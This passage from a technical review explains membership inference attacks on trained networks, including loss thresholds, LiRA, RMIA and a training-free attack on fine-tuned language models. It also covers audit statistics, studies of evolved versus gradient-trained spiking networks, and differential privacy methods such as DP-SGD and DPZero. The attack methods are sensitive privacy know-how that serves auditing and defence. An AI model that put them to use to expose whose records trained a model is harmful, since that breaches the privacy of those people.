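The simplest attack flags a record as a member if the target's loss on it is low, since training lowers the loss on training records. It needs no shadow models. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* how the attack's success depends on overfitting.

They measured success by the attack's advantage, which is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. In their version, the attack calls a record a non-member with probability equal to its loss divided by *B*, the largest possible loss. On average, it therefore calls a share (test loss)/*B* of non-members and a share (training loss)/*B* of members "non-member". The difference between these shares is the advantage:

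advantage = (average test loss − average training loss)/*B*

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *B* is 1 and the advantage equals the generalization gap. For example, a gap of 19 percentage points gives an advantage of 0.19, so the attack would be right 59.5% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members.

Overfitting is therefore enough to cause leakage, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues proved the second point with a training algorithm designed to help the attacker. For each training record, the algorithm uses a secret key to generate a special input and a random-looking answer, then trains the network to give that answer to that input. The network behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so its generalization gap barely changes. An attacker with the key can generate the special input for any record and check whether the network gives the matching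 answer.

Ordinary training can also produce leakage that the gap doesn't reveal. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found two image classifiers with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. The near-zero gaps of some evolved digit classifiers described earlier therefore don't prove that those classifiers protect their training data.

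The ratio of test loss to training loss is often more informative than the gap between training and test accuracy because it also reflects the network's confidence. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) added standard measures against overfitting to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The accuracy gap fell only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, but the loss ratio fell from 71 to 1.9. The share of training images that a strong attack could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%.

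### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, although some have low loss on any network and others have high loss even on networks trained on them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of records with the lowest loss on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which the loss-threshold attack would flag most confidently. Only 48% of them had been in the training data, slightly fewer than random guessing would find. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, instead compares each record's loss with the same record's losses on many shadow models.

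For each record, about half the shadow models train with it and half without. The attacker converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct answer to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which roughly follows a bell curve, then fits one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't. The score is the height of the first curve at the target model's converted confidence, divided by the height of the second at the same point.

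Suppose the target gives the correct answer a confidence of 0.97, which converts to about 3.5. For an unusual record, the curves might be centered on 4 if the record was in the training data and 1 if it wasn't, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 19, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record with curves centered on 3.6 and 3.4, the same confidence gives a ratio of about 1, which is no evidence either way.

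An offline version of the attack needs less computation. It trains only models that haven't seen the record and tests whether the target's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found it at most 20% less successful than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger drop on their overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, where the offline version identified 3.3% of members and the full attack identified 10.3%. An auditor with enough computing power for the full attack should therefore use it.

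### Why a low false-positive rate matters

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share of training records that an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of them at that rate. They advise against relying on average accuracy because it doesn't show whether an attack can identify any record reliably. For example, an attack that is always right about 0.1% of records and guesses at random on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on any record, but only the first reliably reveals whether particular records were used in training.

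The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy is for an even mix of members and non-members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

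On CIFAR-10, LiRA is only about 4 points more accurate than the other two attacks, but it finds 28 times as many members as Shokri and colleagues' attack.

False positives are especially harmful when members are rare. If one candidate in 100 is a member, and an attack finds 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 46% of the candidates it flags are members. If the attack instead finds 40% of members at a false-positive rate of 20%, only 2% of the candidates it flags are members.

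The attack AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including ones too high to be useful to an attacker. It is a reasonable measure of average leakage, though, and with small data sets it may be the only practical one. A test with 30 non-members can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because one false positive makes the rate 3.3%.

### Attacks in current use

According to Jebreel and Sánchez, LiRA is still the benchmark for auditors who can train more than about 128 shadow models. With fewer, RMIA, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), is often a better choice. It compares the record being tested with many random records from the same population and counts how often the evidence of membership is stronger for the tested record by a set margin. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) explains that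 these comparisons make RMIA more effective when shadow models are scarce. That would suit evolved targets, because each shadow model needs a new evolutionary run.

Researchers also still use older attacks and ones that need less computation. *RecPS* (2025) scores the privacy risk of recommender systems with the offline version of LiRA. In their 2026 comparison of evolved and gradient-trained spiking networks, Moshruba and Parsa used a version of Shokri and colleagues' attack with three shadow models.

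Some audits estimate leakage from a single training run, without shadow models. Others plant canaries, artificial records designed to be especially easy to detect. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that single-run audits have limited reliability and that real records may be more or less exposed than canaries.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces an attack that needs only the fine-tuned model and its pretrained original. The attack uses the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. If fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct token at many of those places, the text was probably in the training data. The attack suits models fine-tuned on written examples, but it may not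 work on a model that an evolution strategy trained on scores, because that training doesn't directly raise the probability of a given text.

### How precise a small audit can be

Even if a network leaks nothing, its measured AUC will rarely be exactly 0.5. With *m* members and *n* non-members, it is the share of the *mn* possible pairs in which the member gets the higher score. Without leakage, each pair is a coin toss with variance 1/4. Pairs that share a record aren't independent, though. The chance that one record outranks two others is 1/3 instead of 1/4, so two such pairs have a covariance of 1/12. Each pair shares its member with *n* − 1 other pairs and its non-member with *m* − 1. The variance of the number of pairs won is therefore

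*mn*/4 + *mn*(*n* − 1)/12 + *mn*(*m* − 1)/12 = *mn*(*m* + *n* + 1)/12

Dividing by (*mn*)² and taking the square root gives the standard error of the AUC:

standard error = √((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*))

Moshruba and Parsa used 80% of the iris and breast cancer records for training and 20% for testing. The table shows the formula's results for splits of that size.

| | Iris | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|
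| Members | 120 | 455 |
| Non-members | 30 | 114 |
| Standard error of the AUC without leakage | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Range of 95% of AUCs without leakage | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Expected value of max(AUC, 1 − AUC) without leakage | 0.547 | 0.524 |

A single AUC of 0.57 on Iris is therefore compatible with no leakage. Comparing two networks is even harder because both measurements contain errors. If those errors are independent, the difference in AUC between two Iris networks has a standard error of 0.084, so it would have to exceed about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level.

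The last row of the table shows the effect of reporting max(AUC, 1 − AUC), as Moshruba and Parsa do. They use this measure because an attacker could reverse an attack that does worse than chance. But a real attacker would have to know in advance that reversing it would help, whereas the auditor chooses the direction after seeing the answers. The measure therefore counts random deviations from 0.5 in either direction as leakage. A normally distributed value is on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. For Iris, where the standard deviation is 0.059, the average deviation is 0.80 × 0.059 = 0.047, so a network that leaks nothing has an expected score of about 0.55.

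If the auditor applies the maximum to each run before averaging, adding more runs doesn't remove this bias, and the average settles at about 0.55. The bias can also differ between networks. A network that gives every record the same output has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and a network with only a few possible outputs produces many ties, which keep its AUC closer to 0.5. Such a network could look more private than one with finely graded outputs, even if neither leaks. The auditor should average the raw AUCs and report their spread.

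Each run should also use a new random split. With a fixed split, the same 30 flowers are always the non-members, and if they are unusually easy to classify, all the runs will be wrong in the same direction. Adding training records helps little, since the standard error can't fall below 0.053 with 30 non-members. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,670 members and as many non-members.

### How audits mislead

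A low score may only mean that the attack was weak. When Ilić and colleagues tested their attack on a small language model fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, it found 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best earlier attack found 1.8%, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed most of the leakage.

An attack also scores low when the target is undertrained. The auditor should therefore report the target's accuracy and loss on both training and test data, and include a test in which the attack ought to succeed, such as adding some records with wrong labels to the training data. Carlini and colleagues found that such records were much easier to detect than ordinary ones, since a network can usually reproduce a wrong label only by memorizing it. If an evolved network can't learn the wrong labels, the low score may be due to the network's small size or a short training run.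 If it learns them and the attack still fails, the problem is probably in the attack.

Shadow models that don't match the target network can make an attack look weaker than it is. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, using a similar but different architecture or the wrong one of three gradient-based optimizers weakened the attack only slightly. Training the shadow models with the wrong image alterations weakened it more. None of these tests used evolution, so they don't justify auditing an evolved network with shadow models trained by backpropagation.

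Thresholds can transfer poorly even between well-matched models. Jebreel and Sánchez used shadow models to choose a threshold aimed at a false-positive rate of 0.001% on a CIFAR-10 classifier with little overfitting. The actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between target models. If one in 100 candidates were a member, only about 67% of the flagged records would be members on average.

Some records can be badly exposed even when an attack's average success rate is low. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on CIFAR-10 found 4% of members overall but detected the most vulnerable record 99.9% of the time. Adding safe records to the data would lower the average without protecting that record. However, finding the most exposed records takes many models, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records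 LiRA flagged at extremely low false-positive rates changed considerably from run to run, though rankings by LiRA score were more stable.

Jälkö and colleagues identify another error that could distort a comparison of training methods. When auditors pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold, the false-positive rate can be far higher for some records than for others. Auditors can largely correct this by rescaling each record's scores using the mean and spread of its scores in models that didn't train on it.

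The other error arises when all the models train on large samples from one small pool. Their training sets overlap so much that the outputs vary too little, which makes members and non-members look easier to separate than they are. If each model trains on half the pool and all the variation comes from the choice of records, a true AUC of 0.60 for a record appears as 0.64, and at 80% of the pool it appears as 0.71. The overlap doesn't reduce randomness in the training itself, so the error is smaller for methods whose results vary more from seed to seed. If evolution varies more than gradient descent, the same audit would exaggerate leakage more for gradient-trained networks, making evolution look more private by comparison. An auditor can separate the two sources of variation and correct for the overlap by repeating the audit with different sample sizes.

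## What has been measured about training method and leakage

Researchers at George Mason University compared evolved and gradient-trained spiking networks under membership inference attacks in 2025 and again in October 2026. Both times, the attacks did little or no better than guessing against the evolved networks. The data sets were tiny and the networks differed in much more than their training, so the results support evolutionary training less than they seem to.

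### The 2025 comparison

Moshruba and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether spiking networks leak less than ordinary ones. They tested both kinds on four image datasets and two small tabular datasets, Iris and Breast Cancer, but evolved networks only for the tabular ones. Their attack used one shadow model, trained on 80% of the data, and a support vector machine classifier.

One study trained some spiking networks using backpropagation with an arctangent surrogate gradient, and evolved others with EONS. To test whether the result depended on the evolutionary settings, the researchers varied the population size from 50 to 400 and the mutation and crossover rates from 0.1 to 0.9. They also tried three neuromorphic processor designs and more than one way of converting measurements into spikes.

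| Network | Iris: training / test accuracy | Iris: attack AUC | Breast Cancer: training / test accuracy | Breast Cancer: attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient-trained | 100% / 96.7% | 0.77 | 99.5% / 97.4% | 0.65 |
| Spiking, gradient-trained | 97.0% / 96.7% | 0.57 | 99.6% / 97.0% | 0.55 |
| Spiking, evolved | not reported | 0.50 to 0.53 | not reported | about 0.50 |

Moshruba and colleagues summarize the attack's AUC on evolved networks as 0.50 in every setting, although it reached 0.53 on Iris in the test of population sizes. The attack clearly worked on the ordinary networks, so it can detect large enough leaks on data sets this small.

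The missing accuracies are a serious gap, because a useless network can get the same attack score as a private one. In *Membership Privacy Evaluation in Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Abad and colleagues (2024) trained one spiking network with steps that were far too large. It classified 10.6% of test images correctly, about the same as guessing among the ten classes, and the best of their eight attacks on it was right exactly 50.0% of the time.

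The evolved networks may have been less accurate than the gradient-trained ones. EONS had low accuracy on both data sets when Rodriquez and Ghawaly used a population of 100, and Moshruba and colleagues used populations of 50 and 100 for some of their networks. Moshruba and colleagues checked whether overfitting could explain why ordinary networks leaked more than spiking ones, and found similar generalization gaps in the two, but they report no such check for the evolved networks. They published their code, which the journal lists as functional, so other researchers could probably recover the missing accuracies by running it again.

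### The 2026 follow-up

Moshruba and Parsa repeated the comparison with three shadow models and three ways of turning inputs into spikes. In rate coding, a larger input makes a spike more likely at every time step. In Poisson bursts, a larger input makes a burst more likely at every fifth step, and the number of spikes in the burst is random. In delayed bursts, each input produces four spikes in a row, and a larger input usually starts them earlier.

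On Iris, switching from rate coding to delayed bursts reduced accuracy by 27.3% in evolved networks and 13.8% in gradient-trained networks. These are relative losses, so a network that started at 95% accuracy would fall to about 69% if evolved and 82% if gradient-trained. Moshruba and Parsa attribute the difference to the feedback each method gets, since backpropagation can adjust the weights to the timing of the spikes, while EONS, the evolutionary method, uses only a total score.

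In networks trained with backpropagation, the attack AUC was highest with rate coding, lower with Poisson bursts and lowest with delayed bursts on both data sets. On Breast Cancer, it fell from 0.543 with rate coding to 0.500 with delayed bursts. In evolved networks, it stayed close to 0.5 with all three patterns. Moshruba and Parsa call the results for evolved networks inconclusive about the effect of bursts, because there was almost no measurable leakage under rate coding for bursts to remove. The attack AUC also hardly changed while the evolved networks for Iris lost more than a quarter of their accuracy, so it is a poor indicator of how much any of these networks had learned.

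Moshruba and Parsa attribute the differences mainly to the learning algorithm, since they used the same attack and the same three patterns for both methods. But the networks were also very different. The gradient-trained ones had 1,000 hidden neurons, with 7,000 weights for Iris and 32,000 for Breast Cancer. EONS normally evolves the network's structure, and the best networks that Schuman and colleagues evolved on similar data had one or two hidden neurons. For rate coding, the evolved networks also used a different encoder, which is built into the EONS software.

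Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the choice of neuron model affects leakage. Moshruba and Parsa replaced the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in gradient-trained networks with adaptive ones, which can become harder to trigger after they fire. The attack AUC fell on all five data sets they tested, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The evolved networks in the 2025 study ran on simulated processors with their own neuron models, so some of the networks' apparent privacy could come from the neurons.

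The encoding also affects leakage. Switching to delayed bursts without changing the training method lowered the AUC on Breast Cancer by 0.043, nearly as much as the 0.05 difference between evolved and gradient-trained networks in the 2025 study. Randomness alone didn't lower the AUC consistently, though it usually reduced accuracy, when Moshruba and Parsa shifted spikes in time, added noise to the inputs, or added and deleted spikes at random.

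### How the gaps compare with chance

Iris had 30 non-members and Breast Cancer had 114, so chance alone can produce gaps as large as those reported. The table applies the standard errors derived earlier to the 2025 results. Moshruba and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the effect of chance most if each run used a new split of the records into members and non-members.

| | Iris | Breast Cancer |
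|---|---|---|
| Gradient-trained AUC minus evolved AUC | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of the gap, same split in every run | 0.084 | 0.043 |
| Standard error of the gap, three independent splits | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Size of the gap in standard errors | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

A gap usually has to reach about two standard errors to count as significant. Only the Breast Cancer gap does, and only if all three splits were independent. Combining the two data sets gives 1.4 standard errors with a single split and about 2.5 with three independent ones, so the evidence ranges from unremarkable to suggestive depending on how the researchers divided the records. The 2026 study used the same split every time, so the single-split figures apply to a gap of that size there.

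These calculations treat the errors in the two networks' scores as independent. If both networks were tested on the same records, some of the errors would cancel and the gap would be more reliable than the table suggests. The standard deviations that Moshruba and colleagues report, 0.020 for Iris and 0.017 for Breast Cancer, aren't enough to establish how reliable the gap is. If the split was fixed, they would reflect only the differences between training runs and leave out the effect of which 30 Iris flowers were chosen as non-members.

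A study would need about 1,050 members and 1,050 non-members to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 with one split. Iris has 150 records and Breast Cancer has 569, so both are too small. Moshruba and Parsa used only these two data sets because EONS has to run every candidate on the training data, but tables with a few thousand records would be large enough and still much smaller than the image collections.

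The evolved scores also vary suspiciously little. On Iris, Moshruba and colleagues tested four population sizes, three mutation rates and three crossover rates, and the AUC stayed between about 0.50 and 0.53. If these were ten single runs with independent splits and no leakage, about three should have differed from 0.5 by more than 0.06. Reusing one split would tend to shift all the scores in the same direction, but it wouldn't keep them near 0.5.

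A likely reason is that the attack gave many records the same score, which keeps the AUC near 0.5. The same may have happened with a gradient-trained network, for which Moshruba and Parsa report an AUC of 0.500 on Breast Cancer with delayed bursts. Without leakage or ties, the AUC would be that close to 0.5 only about 1% of the time. Publishing the attack's individual scores would show whether they varied but did not separate members from non-members, or were the same for nearly all records.

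### Gradient-trained networks with equally low scores

The 2025 comparison used only one surrogate for its main gradient-trained networks, and that surrogate may have been an unfavorable choice. *On the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Spiking Neural Networks with Unique Surrogate Gradients* (Moshruba, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) compares five surrogates, each used to train the same kind of network. The table gives its results on the two small data sets.

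| Surrogate | Iris: training / test accuracy | Iris: attack AUC | Breast Cancer: training / test accuracy | Breast Cancer: attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sigmoid | 82.5% / 90.0% | 0.654 | 100% / 100% | 0.494 |
| Arctangent | 96.7% / 93.3% | 0.563 | 100% / 97.4% | 0.538 |
| Spike rate escape | 96.7% / 100% | 0.543 | 100% / 97.4% | 0.512 |
| Triangular | 100% / 100% | 0.510 | 97.6% / 98.2% | 0.497 |
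| Straight-through | 97.5% / 100% | 0.542 | 99.8% / 98.2% | 0.482 |

Several of these networks are highly accurate and have AUCs as close to 0.5 as the evolved ones do. With the triangular surrogate, the Iris network classified every training and test flower correctly and had an AUC of 0.510. With the fast sigmoid, the Breast Cancer network classified every case correctly and had an AUC of 0.494. On these data sets, a network can therefore have an AUC near 0.5 without evolution or any loss of accuracy.

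On Breast Cancer the arctangent had the highest AUC of the five, but all five scores are within two standard errors of 0.5, so their order could be due to chance. The image results are more reliable because they rest on 10,000 test images. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the AUC was 0.547 with the arctangent and 0.518 with the fast sigmoid, and the standard error of that gap is about 0.005. The arctangent therefore leaked more than the fast sigmoid on those two data sets, but on the CIFAR-10 photographs the straight-through surrogate had the highest AUC, at 0.644.

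The arctangent surrogate might leak more because of its shape. Under Li and colleagues' formula, a neuron whose potential is 0.1 from the threshold gets 91% of the maximum signal. With the fast sigmoid, at the slope used in the surrogate study, it gets about 8%. Training on each record can therefore adjust many more neurons under the arctangent, which may help the network fit individual records closely.

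Moshruba and Parsa used the fast sigmoid in the 2026 follow-up, which removes this objection but does not make the baseline more stable. The fast sigmoid had the highest AUC of the five on Iris, 0.654, although that network was the least accurate. On Breast Cancer, fast-sigmoid networks scored 0.494 in the surrogate study and 0.543 with rate coding in the follow-up. The two studies simulated the networks for different numbers of time steps, and the follow-up counted deviations below 0.5 as leakage. Even so, the baseline differed between them by about as much as the whole reported benefit of evolution.

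Weight precision may be another difference, since EONS often evolves small whole-number weights. In the surrogate study, gradient-trained networks with 8-bit weights had an AUC of 0.498 on Breast Cancer and 0.523 on Iris, compared with 0.553 and 0.573 for full-precision networks. The 8-bit networks had test accuracies of 98.2% on Breast Cancer and 95.6% on Iris.

Rounding may not explain all of this drop. The full-precision AUCs and their standard deviations match those from the 2025 comparison, so they may come from networks trained with the arctangent surrogate, whereas the rounded networks used the fast sigmoid. When both sets of networks used the fast sigmoid, the AUC barely changed on Breast Cancer (0.494 before rounding and 0.498 after). On Iris it fell from 0.654 to 0.523, a difference within two standard errors.

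### Spiking networks that leak as much as ordinary ones

Spiking networks may leak little however they are trained, which would explain a low attack score for an evolved one. A result from the 2025 study supports this. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network and a spiking network had nearly identical training accuracy (about 99%) and test accuracy (about 73%), but the attack AUC was 0.82 for the ordinary network and 0.59 for the spiking one.

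Li and colleagues found no such general advantage. They compared ordinary and spiking networks with the same layout, using separate halves of each data set for the target and shadow models. On ordinary pictures, which kind of network was more vulnerable depended on the data set. The best attack on CIFAR-10 was right 72.9% of the time against an ordinary network and 69.4% against a spiking one. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the best attack on another layout was right 69.7% of the time against the ordinary network and 74.1% against the spiking one.

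Spiking networks were more vulnerable to attack than ordinary ones on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness as they happen, the kind of input that suits spiking networks best. On event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, the best attack was right 92.8% of the time against a spiking network and 84.3% against an ordinary one. The spiking network was also more overfitted, with a generalization gap of 50.6 points compared with 42.1, which probably explains much of the difference.

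Li and colleagues also converted ordinary networks into spiking ones after training. For one CIFAR-10 network, conversion reduced the attack's accuracy from 72.9% to 61.4% and test accuracy from 82.0% to 74.4%, while the generalization gap grew slightly. Both versions got their weights from the same gradient-based training, so the drop in attack accuracy must come from how the converted network uses those weights to produce its outputs. An evolved spiking network could appear to leak less for the same reason.

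The number of time steps a spiking network runs for also affects leakage. In *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks*, Guan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) converted ordinary networks into spiking ones, trained them further, and attacked them with a version of RMIA after running them for one, two or four time steps. On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC rose from 0.599 with one step to 0.626 with four, compared with 0.638 for the ordinary network. With one step, each neuron can only fire or stay silent, so members and non-members often produce similar outputs. More steps allow finer differences between outputs, which improve accuracy but also help the attacker.

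Guan and colleagues then strengthened the attack with what they call input dropout, blanking out random parts of each image and averaging the network's confidence over many such versions. The table gives their results, including those for a spiking network that they trained directly, without conversion.

| Network | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: AUC with dropout | CIFAR-100: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: AUC with dropout |
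|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, converted, 2 steps | 87.3% | 0.608 | 0.643 | 62.1% | 0.728 | 0.783 |
| Spiking, converted, 4 steps | 88.2% | 0.626 | 0.647 | 63.9% | 0.776 | 0.808 |
| Spiking, trained directly, 4 steps | 87.0% | 0.639 | 0.676 | 66.9% | 0.596 | 0.621 |
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.638 | not reported | 69.5% | 0.825 | not reported |

Guan and colleagues' results show that a standard attack can underestimate leakage from a network with coarse outputs. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the AUC by 0.040 for the one-step network and by 0.020 for the four-step one. Their conclusion that spiking networks are about as exposed as ordinary ones goes a little too far, because they report the stronger attack only for the spiking networks, and it might have found more leakage in the ordinary ones too.

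Moshruba and Parsa queried each record only once. If the evolved networks on Iris and Breast Cancer produced only a few different outputs, querying each record repeatedly with slightly altered inputs might have revealed more. Testing this would take little compute because the target network would not need to be evolved again.

### Large differences between gradient-based methods

On CIFAR-100, the directly trained network had an AUC of 0.596, and the converted one had 0.776 with the same number of time steps. The directly trained network was also more accurate on test images. These results don't fit Guan and colleagues' claim that vulnerability doesn't depend on how a spiking network is trained, though their CIFAR-10 results do. The converted network started from an ordinary one trained for 200 passes through the data, and it may have kept much of what that network had memorized.

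Both networks used gradient-based training, and the gap of 0.18 between them is far larger than any reported between evolved and gradient-trained spiking networks. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance, given the tens of thousands of images.

Language models are an even more extreme example. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 passages of news text. They updated all the weights in one version and used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, for the other. They then ran the same attack on both versions, using another 10,000 passages that were not in the fine-tuning data for comparison. They repeated the experiment with two larger models.

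| Model | Members found, full fine-tuning | Members found, LoRA | AUC, full fine-tuning | AUC, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.999 | 0.840 |

The shares of members found are measured at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of members, so the 1.5% found for the smallest model is barely better than guessing. The attack's AUC of 0.553 on that model still shows leakage, because the standard error with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members is only 0.004. The same AUC on Iris could easily be due to chance, because that dataset has only 150 examples.

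LoRA gave less protection to the larger models. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA setting, and a setting that trains more weights might leak more. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the number of trainable weights from the effect of how closely each version fitted the text. It does show that two versions of the same model, trained by backpropagation on the same data, can be at nearly opposite ends of the leakage scale.

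A comparison with evolution therefore depends heavily on the choice of gradient-based method. An evolved language model might seem to leak much less than a fully fine-tuned one but no less than one trained with LoRA. Evolution strategies change nearly all the weights, as full fine-tuning does, but they usually train on scores instead of given texts, so neither column of the table can be used to predict how much such a model would leak.

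## Adding a privacy guarantee to either kind of training

Even if one attack fails against a network, a better one might succeed. Differential privacy limits every possible attack by limiting how much any one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's results. Developers get this guarantee by capping each record's influence and adding random noise, which they can do with gradients, loss differences or fitness scores.

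### The definition

A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and every set *O* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *O*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *O*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Apart from the small allowance δ, often 0.00001, one person's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and at most 7.4 times as likely when ε is 2. Some researchers compare data sets that differ by one replaced record, and others compare data sets that differ by one added or removed record, so their values of ε are not exactly comparable. The calculations below use replacement.

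The definition also caps the accuracy of membership inference on an even mix of members and non-members at 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + exp(ε)), as Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACZero*. The cap is 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 73.1% for 1, 88.1% for 2 and 99.8% for 6. A guarantee with an ε of 6 therefore rules out very little, although real attacks usually do much worse than the cap.

The attack AUC of 0.50 that Moshruba and colleagues measured on evolved networks does not guarantee privacy. It describes one attack on two data sets, averaged over records, while differential privacy has to hold for every attack and every pair of data sets. Ordinary selection can't satisfy differential privacy if the attacker knows the random seed. If two candidates do equally well on 119 of 120 records, the last record decides which one wins. One version of that record can make the first candidate win with probability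 1 and another with probability 0, which no finite ε with a δ below 1 allows.

### Private gradient descent

The standard private method for gradient-based training is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent.

1. Compute a separate gradient *gᵢ* for each record.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖).
3. Average the clipped gradients and add independent bell-curve noise to every entry.
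4. Update the weights, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

After clipping, replacing one of *n* records changes the average by at most Δ = 2*C*/*n*. A convenient way to keep the total is zero-concentrated differential privacy, which measures privacy cost by a number ρ. Noise with standard deviation *s* costs Δ²/(2*s*²) per step, and the costs of successive steps add up. At the end, the total converts to

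ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

A total ρ of 0.1 gives an ε of about 2.25 when δ is 0.00001.

Suppose we train on 60,000 records for 1,000 steps with *C* = 1 and a total ρ of 0.1. Each entry of the gradient then needs noise of (2/60,000) × √(1,000/0.2), or about 0.0024. With a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 2.4, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1. With only 1,000 records, the noise vector would have a length of about 141. Training can still work with a fair amount of noise because most of it is at right angles to the gradient. Developers also reduce the privacy loss by using a random batch at each step, since each record is then absent from most steps.

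Moshruba and colleagues trained spiking and ordinary networks with DP-SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, with ε between 0.22 and 2.00, accuracy fell by an average of 12.87% in spiking networks and 19.55% in ordinary ones. DP-SGD requires gradients, so it can't protect the networks they evolved with EONS.

### Adding noise to one number

Zeroth-order training needs noise on only one number per step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DPZero*, and Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, developed nearly the same method independently. Tang's version is called DP-ZO. Each step draws a random direction *u* and measures every record's loss slightly forwards and slightly backwards along it. The update is

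*w* ← *w* − α × (average of clip(*dᵢ*) + *z*) × *u*

Here *dᵢ* is record *i*'s loss difference divided by the distance between the two points, clip(*dᵢ*) limits *dᵢ* to the range −*C* to *C*, and *z* is the noise. If *C* is 1 and three records have differences of 0.3, −0.2 and 4.0, clipping lowers their average from 1.37 to 0.37. The direction *u* doesn't depend on the data, so it can be public.

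Clipping affects training even without noise. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) shows that clipping gradually changes how much weight each record gets and creates a trade-off between accuracy, loss and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

Adding noise to one number moves the weights about as far as adding noise to a million, because the update multiplies that number by a direction whose length is about 1,000 in a network with a million weights. With the settings of the earlier example, the noise again moves the weights by about 2.4 before the step size is applied. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that DPZero's error grows with the number of weights *d* as (log *d*)√*d*, while that of private gradient descent grows as √*d*. Adding noise to the whole zeroth-order estimate would be much worse, at *d*√*d*. If the loss curves in only a few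 directions, as it seems to in fine-tuning, the number of those directions replaces *d* under the square root.

Using a larger population doesn't require more privacy noise in the update. Gong and Li (2025) explain in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* that measuring *q* directions per step requires *q* times the noise variance on each measurement. Averaging the *q* results cancels that increase, and the error from measuring too few directions shrinks as *q* grows. In their tests, increasing *q* from one to five raised DPZero's accuracy by 1.0 to 7.2 points.

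DPZero saves memory, as ES does, and avoids computing a separate gradient for every record. When Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million weights, DPZero used 2.6 gigabytes of memory, while a private version of the gradient-based optimizer Adam used 16.7. DPZero took 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for Adam.

### Accuracy at equal privacy

The table compares the two kinds of training at an ε of 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues produced the RoBERTa results, and Gong and Li produced the others. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

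| Task | Gradient-based, private | DPZero | Gradient-based, not private | Zeroth-order, not private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, movie reviews (RoBERTa) | 90.5 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| TREC, question topics (RoBERTa) | 85.0 | 82.0 | 95.9 | 88.9 |
| MNLI, logical inference (RoBERTa) | 70.3 | 62.7 | 81.4 | 69.2 |
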